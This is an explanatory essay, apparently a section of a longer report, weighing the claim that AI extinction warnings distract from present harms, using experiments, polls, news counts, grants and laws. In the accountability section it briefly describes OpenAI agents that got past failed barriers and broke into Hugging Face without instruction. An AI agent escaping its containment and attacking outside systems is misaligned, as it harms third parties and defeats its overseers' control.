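This answers the charge that the numbers are useless, but they are still beliefs, not measurements. A p(doom) can be compared with a nuclear estimate only if the person giving it specifies the outcome, the date and the assumptions. Irving's 50% has no date, so it can't be used in the calculation. Hubinger's figure has a date and an outcome, and if it is even roughly right, AI has a higher expected death toll than nuclear weapons, even assuming a 1% yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion. A quarter of that figure would still be slightly above the threshold, but a hundredth would be well below it.

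## Why do some researchers say such claims distract from more pressing issues?

Some critics think it is a mistake even to argue over Hubinger's 10%. In an essay for Prospect after Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball wrote that the real counter-argument was "not about the numbers or probabilities" but about who frames the question. He thinks journalists have let the AI industry set the terms of the debate. His complaint is one version of the distraction argument, that talk of AI catastrophe takes attention and political effort away from the damage AI does now.

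The argument became prominent in 2023, after the Statement on AI Risk. In June the journal Nature published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) quote and criticise it in *Nature and the Machines*. In August Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made a similar case in Scientific American. They wanted people to look at wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and the spread of surveillance.

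The best-known proponent of this argument in 2026 is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a scientific paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. At the start of December she told CNN that the conversation about AI keeps shifting to imagined future machines and rivalry between countries, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. She thinks this draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies.

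In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru described a 2015 conversation with Elon Musk. She asked him whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Musk was ranking dangers by their worst case, as Parfit might have done, while Gebru cared more about the damage already under way.

Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging app Signal, objects on moral grounds. In a Slate interview quoted in Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and many others. She argued that waiting for a danger that threatens everybody implies that their troubles "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person". That is a fair criticism of anyone who counts only extinction as serious, but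 it doesn't show that the larger danger is small. An engineered epidemic of the kind Gates fears would probably kill the most people in countries with the weakest hospitals.

The distraction argument works only if the risk of extinction is fairly small, though it need not be zero. If AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone within ten years, it would be odd to call a debate about that a distraction. Gebru can do so without contradiction because she believes that "magical machine gods don't exist". Many disputes about distraction are therefore partly about how likely extinction is, even when neither side mentions a number.

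### The harms they consider more pressing

The deadliest recent case is a pair of missile strikes that destroyed a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, killing 156 people. *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, says that a United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It also cites Bloomberg's finding that the Pentagon's overreliance on Maven, an AI targeting system from Palantir, was a major factor, along with out-of-date intelligence about the site. Planners were rushing to identify about 1,000 targets in the war's first hours, which left people little time to check the list. The American government has not accepted responsibility.

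Discrimination by software is older and better documented. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles to decide whom to suspect of fraud, and wrongly told tens of thousands of families to repay large sums, which pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, describe that case and another from American health care, where a program meant to direct extra care to the sickest patients discriminated against Black people. The program measured need by the cost of past treatment, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who exposed the problem in *Science* in 2019, calculated that correcting it would raise the Black share of patients flagged for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

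Whittaker's main concern is surveillance. She points out that private companies hold detailed files on billions of people and train AI on such data. Police use of face recognition can also harm individuals. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home for a shop theft he had not committed, because software had wrongly matched his photograph to a blurry security recording. They held him for about 30 hours. Gebru and Joy Buolamwini had already shown in 2018 that commercial face-analysis programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

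The writer Cory Doctorow sees AI mostly as a labour issue. His book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, as quoted in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), borrows the word "centaur" from automation theory, where it means a person assisted by a machine. He calls a person directed by a machine a "reverse centaur", and cites the low pay and constant monitoring at companies such as Uber and Amazon. AI also depends on work that its users never see. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and abuse, so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid them.

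Faked recordings can mislead voters. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of residents received a phone call in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. American regulators later fined the political consultant behind it $6 million.

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency. That includes ordinary computing as well as AI. The agency expected the amount to more than double by 2030, largely because of AI.

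Gebru and Whittaker trace many of these harms to the concentration of power in a few companies. Google's contract with the Pentagon is a recent example. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2025 Google dropped its bans on AI for weapons and surveillance. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to permit "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", which damaged its business, according to Turner in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Google then signed its contract with the Pentagon.

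NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* reports that the contract includes a statement that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. About 600 employees had petitioned against classified work, and Alex Turner, a research scientist, had sent the laboratory's chief executive a 25-page counterproposal. Neither had any visible effect on the terms.

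These events have already happened, so nobody has to estimate their probability. The critics have a strong case if "more pressing" means more certain. They have a fairly strong case if it means easier to do something about, since a police force can stop using a faulty program tomorrow. If they mean that these harms are worse than the danger Coxon describes, the comparison depends on how probable that danger is. Expected deaths are a poor measure for that comparison because they leave out false arrests and lost privacy.

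### Is there only so much attention to go round?

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries most about lawmakers. He says in the Prospect essay that if governments build rules around "a future fantasy", they "lose sight of where the real power lies" and neglect the technology already in use. A parliament has limited time for debate and few members who understand AI, so hearings on superintelligence could easily displace hearings on police software.

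In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp offer some evidence about money and access. They work for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making. They report that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. A fellowship it paid for placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. In Europe, *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that the warning about extinction appeared in a speech to the EU parliament. By contrast, Gebru has told The Markup that researchers who uncover present harms are "extremely under-resourced".

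These examples show that the warnings reached powerful people, but not that other issues lost attention or funding as a result. Open Philanthropy also gives heavily to global health, so if its donors stopped fearing AI, they might give more to that and still spend nothing on algorithmic discrimination. A fellow in a senator's office adds to the staff time available for AI policy as well as influencing how it is used. A single law can also cover both subjects. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI that threaten people's rights now, such as social scoring, and requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

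Alarm can also bring AI policy attention it would not otherwise have had. One critic of the September warnings, in The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, thinks they serve the industry but welcomes the fact that more lawmakers were talking seriously about regulation. States and cities were acting too.

Some researchers thought such claims were a distraction well before the current dispute. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. The participants complained that public discussion swings between treating AI as a cure for everything and as a menace, and all of them found this polarisation unhelpful. Chubb and her colleagues note that they studied what experts believe about these stories, not the stories themselves. Experiments and records of what people read and what legislators do would be better evidence of whether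 such claims divert attention.

Turner is a counterexample, because his fear of extinction did not stop him from paying attention to autonomous weapons. He led the 2021 work on why the best plan for most goals keeps options open, which is one of the standard arguments for fearing loss of control, and he still ranks extinction as the greater danger. But he spent months campaigning against Google's contract, resigned in June 2026 when he lost, and had not taken another job when he wrote about it.

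Turner writes that Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed a call for limits on AI that named autonomous weapons as an example, stayed publicly silent when defending those limits meant opposing the American government. He makes a similar complaint about Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against such weapons for more than a decade. People stay silent for many reasons, and Turner's disappointment in people he had hoped would help him may have affected his account. But if it is accurate, it gives Stilgoe's point some support, because warning about a future machine usually makes fewer enemies than opposing a current contract.

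### Do AI companies gain from the fear?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A company exaggerates what its product can do, and a critic who believes the exaggeration warns that such a powerful product must be dangerous. The warning makes the product sound even more impressive. Vinsel was writing in 2021 about critics who believed social media companies' boasts about manipulating users, so his term can also apply to warnings about present harms, such as the claim that deepfakes can swing any election.

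Others have since applied it to talk of extinction. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that insiders who say their work could end humanity are also saying that it is of the greatest importance and deserves enormous investment. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. In his view, people who think AI could be catastrophic justify building it by telling themselves that they had better do so before somebody less careful does. The critic Paris Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, is more suspicious and asks readers not to treat the industry as a trustworthy narrator. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz takes a position between the two. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), she said that such forecasts might be marketing "at least in part" for some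 people, and warned against companies "selling risk management while increasing systemic risk".

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, disputes the theory that the warnings are marketing, because he thinks they work against the companies' interests. AI is already unpopular in the United States, and politicians have used the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses. A pause would hurt companies that must grow quickly to justify their valuations before they go public. He concludes that the warnings are "a massive failure" as marketing. He thinks they work better for the whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though he adds that this doesn't make the whistleblowers wrong.

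Kantrowitz is persuasive about September 2026, when the warnings helped produce a bill that included prison terms. He is less persuasive about the decade before. Few voters were listening until recently, but investors and talented engineers were, and they might well have been drawn to a technology that its makers described as the most consequential in history. Not every company uses such warnings. Palantir sells AI for war, and its chief technology officer calls the fear of extinction a doomsday cult.

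The theory that these warnings are marketing is also hard to test if it can explain both a share sale and a delay, because neither outcome is then evidence for it. Gebru told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had been raising the alarm because they were about to sell shares and wanted defence contracts, and that they were "now" using it as an excuse not to sell shares.

#### Regulatory capture

Gebru also accuses the companies of wanting to write their own rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google signed a set of voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in Goodman's (2026) interview *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru argued that the companies present faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby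 for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws.

Companies can capture regulation in two ways. Strict rules can keep out competitors. If a licence required $20 million of safety tests, a company with revenue of $20 billion could easily pay for them, but a start-up with $10 million could not enter the market. Weak rules leave big companies free to do as they like while appearing responsible. Voluntary standards are weak rules, and they fit Gebru's charge of self-policing. It is less clear that talk of extinction led to them, since the president who signed them had called that danger a hoax two weeks earlier. The companies may have wanted the standards because public alarm had made binding laws more likely.

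In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the Statement on AI Risk, sponsored a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the statement, opposed the bill, as did Meta, and the governor vetoed it. This supports Gebru's suspicion that some companies prefer warnings that stay general. But it counts against the idea that people who warn of extinction are working for the companies, because the group that published the statement backed a binding rule that the companies opposed.

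*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, proposes another test of whether companies mean what they say. It argues that if industry leaders who signed the statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe people out, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments. None of them did. Most signatories, however, were worried about later systems. A chief executive can also believe in the danger and keep building for the reason Seymour describes, that a rival would otherwise get there first. That reason is convenient for the executive, which is grounds for suspicion, but it may still be true.

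### Does the blame move to the machine?

The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement that leaves nobody responsible for a decision. For example, a clerk may agree that a customer deserves a refund but say the computer won't allow it. The clerk didn't make the rule, and the customer can't reach whoever did.

The Contrarian's critic calls superintelligence the ultimate accountability sink, citing the July break-in at Hugging Face. The critic argues that OpenAI presented the agents as a mysterious discovery that it needed more resources to control, instead of admitting "look at this weapon we made and the crime we did with it". Gebru had made the same complaint about words such as "intelligent", which in her view let companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". Seymour adds that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat,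 so the word "goal" treats a pattern in its output as a cause.

OpenAI chose to run agents on unsolvable problems, behind barriers that failed, for two months without noticing. A description that starts with the agents' goals leaves that out. But nobody told the agents to attack anyone, and an investigator who ignored this would miss what made the event different from an ordinary hack. A report can include both facts, just as the law in many places makes a dog's owner pay for a bite the owner didn't order.

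People who warn of extinction seldom excuse the companies. Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives, and Sanders wants to send offenders to prison. Language that shifts blame is at least as common in discussions of present harms. The column about Minab calls AI "an accessory to mass murder", although by its own account people bought the system, set the pace and launched the missiles. An officer could deflect blame by saying "the AI chose the target" without ever mentioning superintelligence.

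### Who counts as an expert?

In the Prospect essay, Bender complains about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists treat people in the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, as the authorities and put everyone else in the "sceptics box". Ball gives an example from the BBC programme Newsnight, where Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. According to the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a group of academic ethicists made a related charge, accusing technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolising the debate.

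Insiders do know some things that outsiders don't. METR's researchers needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast its models were improving, and companies see what their systems do long before anyone else. On the pace of AI progress, specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament did better than generalists, though neither group did well. But an estimate of extinction also depends on how epidemics spread, how governments react and whether a power grid can run without people. Hubinger's job gives him no special knowledge of those. His figure deserves attention for the part that depends on what AI will be able to do.

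The claim that industry dominates the warnings is also partly out of date. Brauner and Chan, who helped collect signatures for the Statement on AI Risk, say that most signatories were academics with no job in the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak more freely.

Critics of the industry also rely on inside experience. Gebru, Whittaker and Turner all worked at Google, which is partly why their accounts carry weight. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined to work on routing electricity more efficiently. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company whose technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". Reporters would get a fuller picture if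 they treated Liguori's knowledge of what Google sells and Coxon's knowledge of what Anthropic fears as the same kind of evidence, and asked historians and epidemiologists about the rest.

### Could the same rules serve both concerns?

Brauner and Chan think society doesn't have to choose between addressing present and future harms, because both have the same causes. One cause is that engineers don't know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended. The American health-care program was optimized for low cost when its makers wanted it to identify need, and a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would be the same mistake on a larger scale. The other cause is that companies and agencies rush systems into use because competition rewards speed and nobody holds them responsible for the damage. The journalist Kelsey Piper regretted in Vox in 2022 that people working on bias and people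 working on alignment so often acted as rivals.

Brauner and Chan propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, human control over critical decisions, and more money for research on safety and social effects. Audits are the most convincing way to address both current harms and the risk of losing control of AI. Auditors have already exposed bias in face recognition, and the same right of access would let them look for signs that a model is evading control. Human control would also help with both problems, provided the person has time to think. Planners checking 1,000 targets in a few hours do not have that time, even if the rules require human control.

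Monitoring computing power overlaps much less with efforts to address current harms. It would reveal a company training an enormous model, but the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud without a giant data centre. A permanent ban on superintelligence would not have helped those families either. A government that adopted only the measures Sanders or Coxon wants would not address most of the harms on Gebru's list, which is a drawback even if the measures are wise.

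Müller and Spielkamp have a deeper reason to doubt that the two camps can cooperate. They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now. Longtermists who count future generations, as Parfit did, will put even a 1% chance of extinction ahead of any present injustice. As long as such calculations dominate, Müller and Spielkamp write, "genuine dialogue remains impossible".

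That is a good objection to people who reason in this way and to anyone who treats a violation of somebody's rights as a small quantity in a calculation. It doesn't apply to Hubinger, who fears for people alive now and over the next ten years. An expected 830 million deaths would be serious even without counting future generations. It doesn't apply to Turner either, who drew his list of remedies from a dispute over a weapons contract: binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company can't quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. Gebru wants existing laws enforced against AI companies, and somebody who fears extinction can agree with her without giving up that concern.

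## Is there evidence that attention is taken away?

According to the distraction argument, talk of extinction reduces attention to present harms such as lost jobs and biased software. That attention could be people's worry about these harms, the space editors give them, the money funders spend on them, or the time legislators have for them. Researchers have run experiments on people's worry, but for editors, funders and legislators there are only counts and examples. These are hard to interpret because present harms might get more attention than before and still get less than if nobody had mentioned extinction.

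### The Zurich experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested the effect on worry directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments from 2024, with 10,800 people in all. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them after seeing the results. In each experiment, one hypothesis was that extinction stories distract people from AI's immediate harms.

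Participants were in four groups. Three groups each read five short news items, consisting of a headline and opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing and served as the comparison. ChatGPT wrote the items by reworking real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' items would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

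All participants then rated a set of possible outcomes. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They later realised that this "capability" question might confuse how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they put all three questions to a larger sample to see whether the earlier results replicated.

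The table shows how much the extinction items changed the average rating. A dagger marks a change that is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | February (3,000 Americans) | May (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
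| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In February they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of a distraction effect. The June result pointed the same way but was too weak to count. These results are roughly what one would expect if an alarming story about AI makes people think a little worse of AI in general.

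In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 lower, as the distraction argument predicts. A single test would rarely show a fall that large by chance. But Hoes and Gilardi ran 69 tests, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for the number of tests. The corrected P-value was 0.051, just above the threshold. That is hardly different from 0.049, and somebody who already believed in the distraction effect could fairly have taken the result as support.

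The fall did not reappear in June, when the rating rose by 0.11. The P-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. Weighting the two experiments equally gives an average fall of about 0.16 points out of ten, which could easily be due to chance. Some doubt remains because the experiments differed. Half of the participants in May were British and none in June were, and the May participants rated only one statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them.

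#### What people were rating

Participants in June rated present harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are more concerned about present harms, but the ratings don't quite show that. Biased software already exists, so anyone asked should say it will almost certainly cause trouble in the next ten years, even if extinction frightens them more.

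More strangely, people rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, and even of AI's benefits. It's hard to see how someone who had pictured everybody dying could rate that no higher than misinformation. Perhaps many participants gave high ratings to anything that sounded important. If so, small changes in the ratings don't mean much in either direction.

A rating scale also doesn't force people to choose between dangers. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, while an editor has one front page and a committee has a few hearing days. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the outcomes, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

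The participants were paid members of an online panel, balanced by sex and political leaning, who read five items once and answered straight away. Someone following the news in September 2026 saw the same story every day for weeks. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites Swedish research in which issues that got more news coverage came to seem more important to the public over time. Such an effect would build up slowly, so a single sitting would probably miss it.

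Hoes describes the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" attention to present problems. The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately draw people's attention away from present harms, but they were not designed to show what editors, funders or legislators do.

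### Did worry shift in September 2026?

The experiments ended more than two years before Coxon resigned, so the evidence on how the public reacted to the 2026 warnings comes from polls. The warnings did reach people. By 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

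General opinion of AI barely moved. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them, poll finds* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University in March that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the figure at 53% at the end of September. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change about the size of the margin of error.

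Many Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. In the autumn, AP-NORC found 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The polls worded their questions differently, so these figures can't be compared precisely.

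At the end of the month, 73% of respondents told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Other worries persisted alongside this one. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also considered limiting environmental harm highly important.

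As with the Zurich ratings, people could give every item the highest rating. Some pollsters made them choose. Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in mid-September. In an undated poll reported in *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation asked voters whether economic disruption or loss of control worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

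These answers are some evidence against the idea that the takeover story had captured the public's attention. But "humans using AI to harm humanity" covers Gates's bioterrorist as well as an employer's biased hiring software, so the category includes more than present harms.

Jobs are the best-documented present worry. In August 2025, 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025), and CBS News still found wide concern about jobs a week after Coxon's resignation. Hardly any of the published questions cover wrongful arrests or discriminatory software, the harms that Gebru and Bender put near the top, so the polls can't show whether concern about those harms fell. The scarcity of such questions may be a small sign of neglect, though pollsters might have left them out anyway.

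#### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon resigned, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They voted against the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

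The complaints began before the September alarm. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) reports that in October 2025, 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, more than were concerned about the effects of cryptocurrency, meat production or air travel. In a poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named lost jobs.

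People still voted with their electricity bills in mind after weeks of talk about extinction. This is better evidence than a poll because a vote has consequences, but it is limited. Data centre measures reach the ballot only where opponents have already organised, and no measure about superintelligence was competing with them. Some voters may have opposed a data centre because they feared what companies would build in it, in which case the extinction debate would have helped the local campaigns. Nobody can tell from the totals how many voted for that reason.

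### What the news covered

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count of news stories about AI's dangers. The researchers gathered English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used an AI model to identify and categorize the harms each one mentioned, which left 16,312 articles. An article could fall into several categories or into none of those shown here.

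| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in only about 7% of articles, even though the period includes the Statement on AI Risk and the months of argument that followed. Discrimination alone appeared in 13%. These figures are evidence against the view that extinction took over the news in 2023.

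The count has weaknesses. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham's team from retrieving about three-quarters of the articles they wanted, so the sample overrepresents free news sites. The model put about 15% of a test sample into plainly wrong categories. The count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. The published shares cover the whole period, so they can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose.

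Coverage varied with the outlet's politics. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones, while environmental harm appeared in 0.7% and 2.4%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of six countries, found that right-leaning American outlets wrote about AI safety in terms of mass harm and extinction, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Counts of "AI safety" stories can therefore mislead, because some of those stories are about faulty products.

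Evidence on change over time comes from smaller studies. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people read 400 sentences from news stories that used the language of danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35% to 64% in one reader's judgment and from 31% to 67.5% in the other's. Most of the rise seemed to come from specific abuses such as fraud, and some from vaguer unease. In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues classified 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI, the latest from October 2023, and found a growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards.

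Both studies suggest that coverage of present harms grew over the same period as coverage of extinction. But they are small, and the Swedish one covers only that country's opinion pages. Neither can show how much more coverage present harms would have received without the extinction story.

The evidence for September 2026 is mostly impressions. *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026) reports that ABC and NBC both opened their evening news with fears of an AI apocalypse. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) restated the distraction argument on the day of those broadcasts. Bonilla, who writes for a conservative group that monitors the press, accused both networks of campaigning. Bode (2026), who writes from a very different perspective, also complains in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*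 that the press spent weeks on doom. In Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument*, a Swedish columnist who looks at 50 to 80 news sites each morning guessed that about one headline in three was about AI, but he was lumping together stories about lost jobs, lost savings and lost lives.

Three observers who disagree about nearly everything else were probably right that there was a great deal of news coverage of an AI apocalypse. A lead story displaces others because a newscast has a fixed length. Stories about biased software seldom lead the evening news, so the apocalypse coverage more likely took time from the election campaign or a war. A proper count would help, but *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still scarce.

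The data-centre votes are a reason not to rely too heavily on such counts. Environmental harm received about a quarter as much coverage as extinction up to October 2024, yet two years later campaigners who raised it were winning local votes.

### Grants

Money is closer to what the critics mean by resources, but there is little public evidence on it. At the end of 2023, an AI governance researcher who leaned towards the side that fears extinction collected several indicators from the months after the Statement on AI Risk. These are now dated, but they come from the time when the distraction argument was new.

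Funders continued to support groups working on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to fight bias in software, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The MacArthur Foundation added $500,000 over two years. Together, the two newer grants average nearly $700,000 a year, compared with about $110,000 for the 2021 grant.

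Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute did less well. In 2021 the two foundations gave it grants worth about $830,000 a year. The only new grant the researcher listed for 2023, from Ford, was worth $550,000 a year, about a third less, though other donors may have made up the difference. Two organisations are too few to represent a whole field, and foundations often settle grants months in advance, so any shift in their priorities might not have shown up until 2024 or later.

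In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without saying over how many years. Müller and Spielkamp trace a larger sum, $336 million, from a single donor, Open Philanthropy, to alignment research. This supports the claim that work on extinction risk is better funded, but it does not show that the money would otherwise have gone to Gebru.

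The same researcher also found that Google search interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" was higher after the extinction debate became prominent, though interest in autonomous weapons was lower. Bender, Whittaker and Narayanan gained Twitter followers faster than before. All of this is weak evidence, as the researcher admitted, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to everything about AI at the time.

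### Laws

Policymakers have done more about present harms than the distraction argument suggests. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, written at the height of the first extinction debate, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the safety of the most powerful models. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That May he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Congress had passed no law on superintelligence by early December 2026.

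California's record is more mixed. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the catastrophe bill sponsored by the Center for AI Safety's political arm and signed laws against sexual deepfakes and deceptive election deepfakes. A year later he signed a catastrophe law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they guard against incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Two weeks after that he signed a law requiring companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. He also vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or sack people.

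The veto was a defeat for people worried about present harms, and it came in the same season as a victory for people worried about catastrophe. But Newsom objected that the bill would burden businesses using harmless tools. Much the same thing happened in Colorado, which passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and then postponed it after technology companies and its own governor objected. Pressure from business explains legislators' retreats on discrimination better than fear of superintelligence does.

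Narayanan, who helped argue in 2023 that extinction was not an urgent priority, has changed his mind about distraction. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote that he had been wrong and had thought so for more than a year. He distinguished the effect on individual opinion from the effect on groups that lobby governments, and thought the feared distraction had not happened in either case. Since Biden's order, he wrote, people working on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

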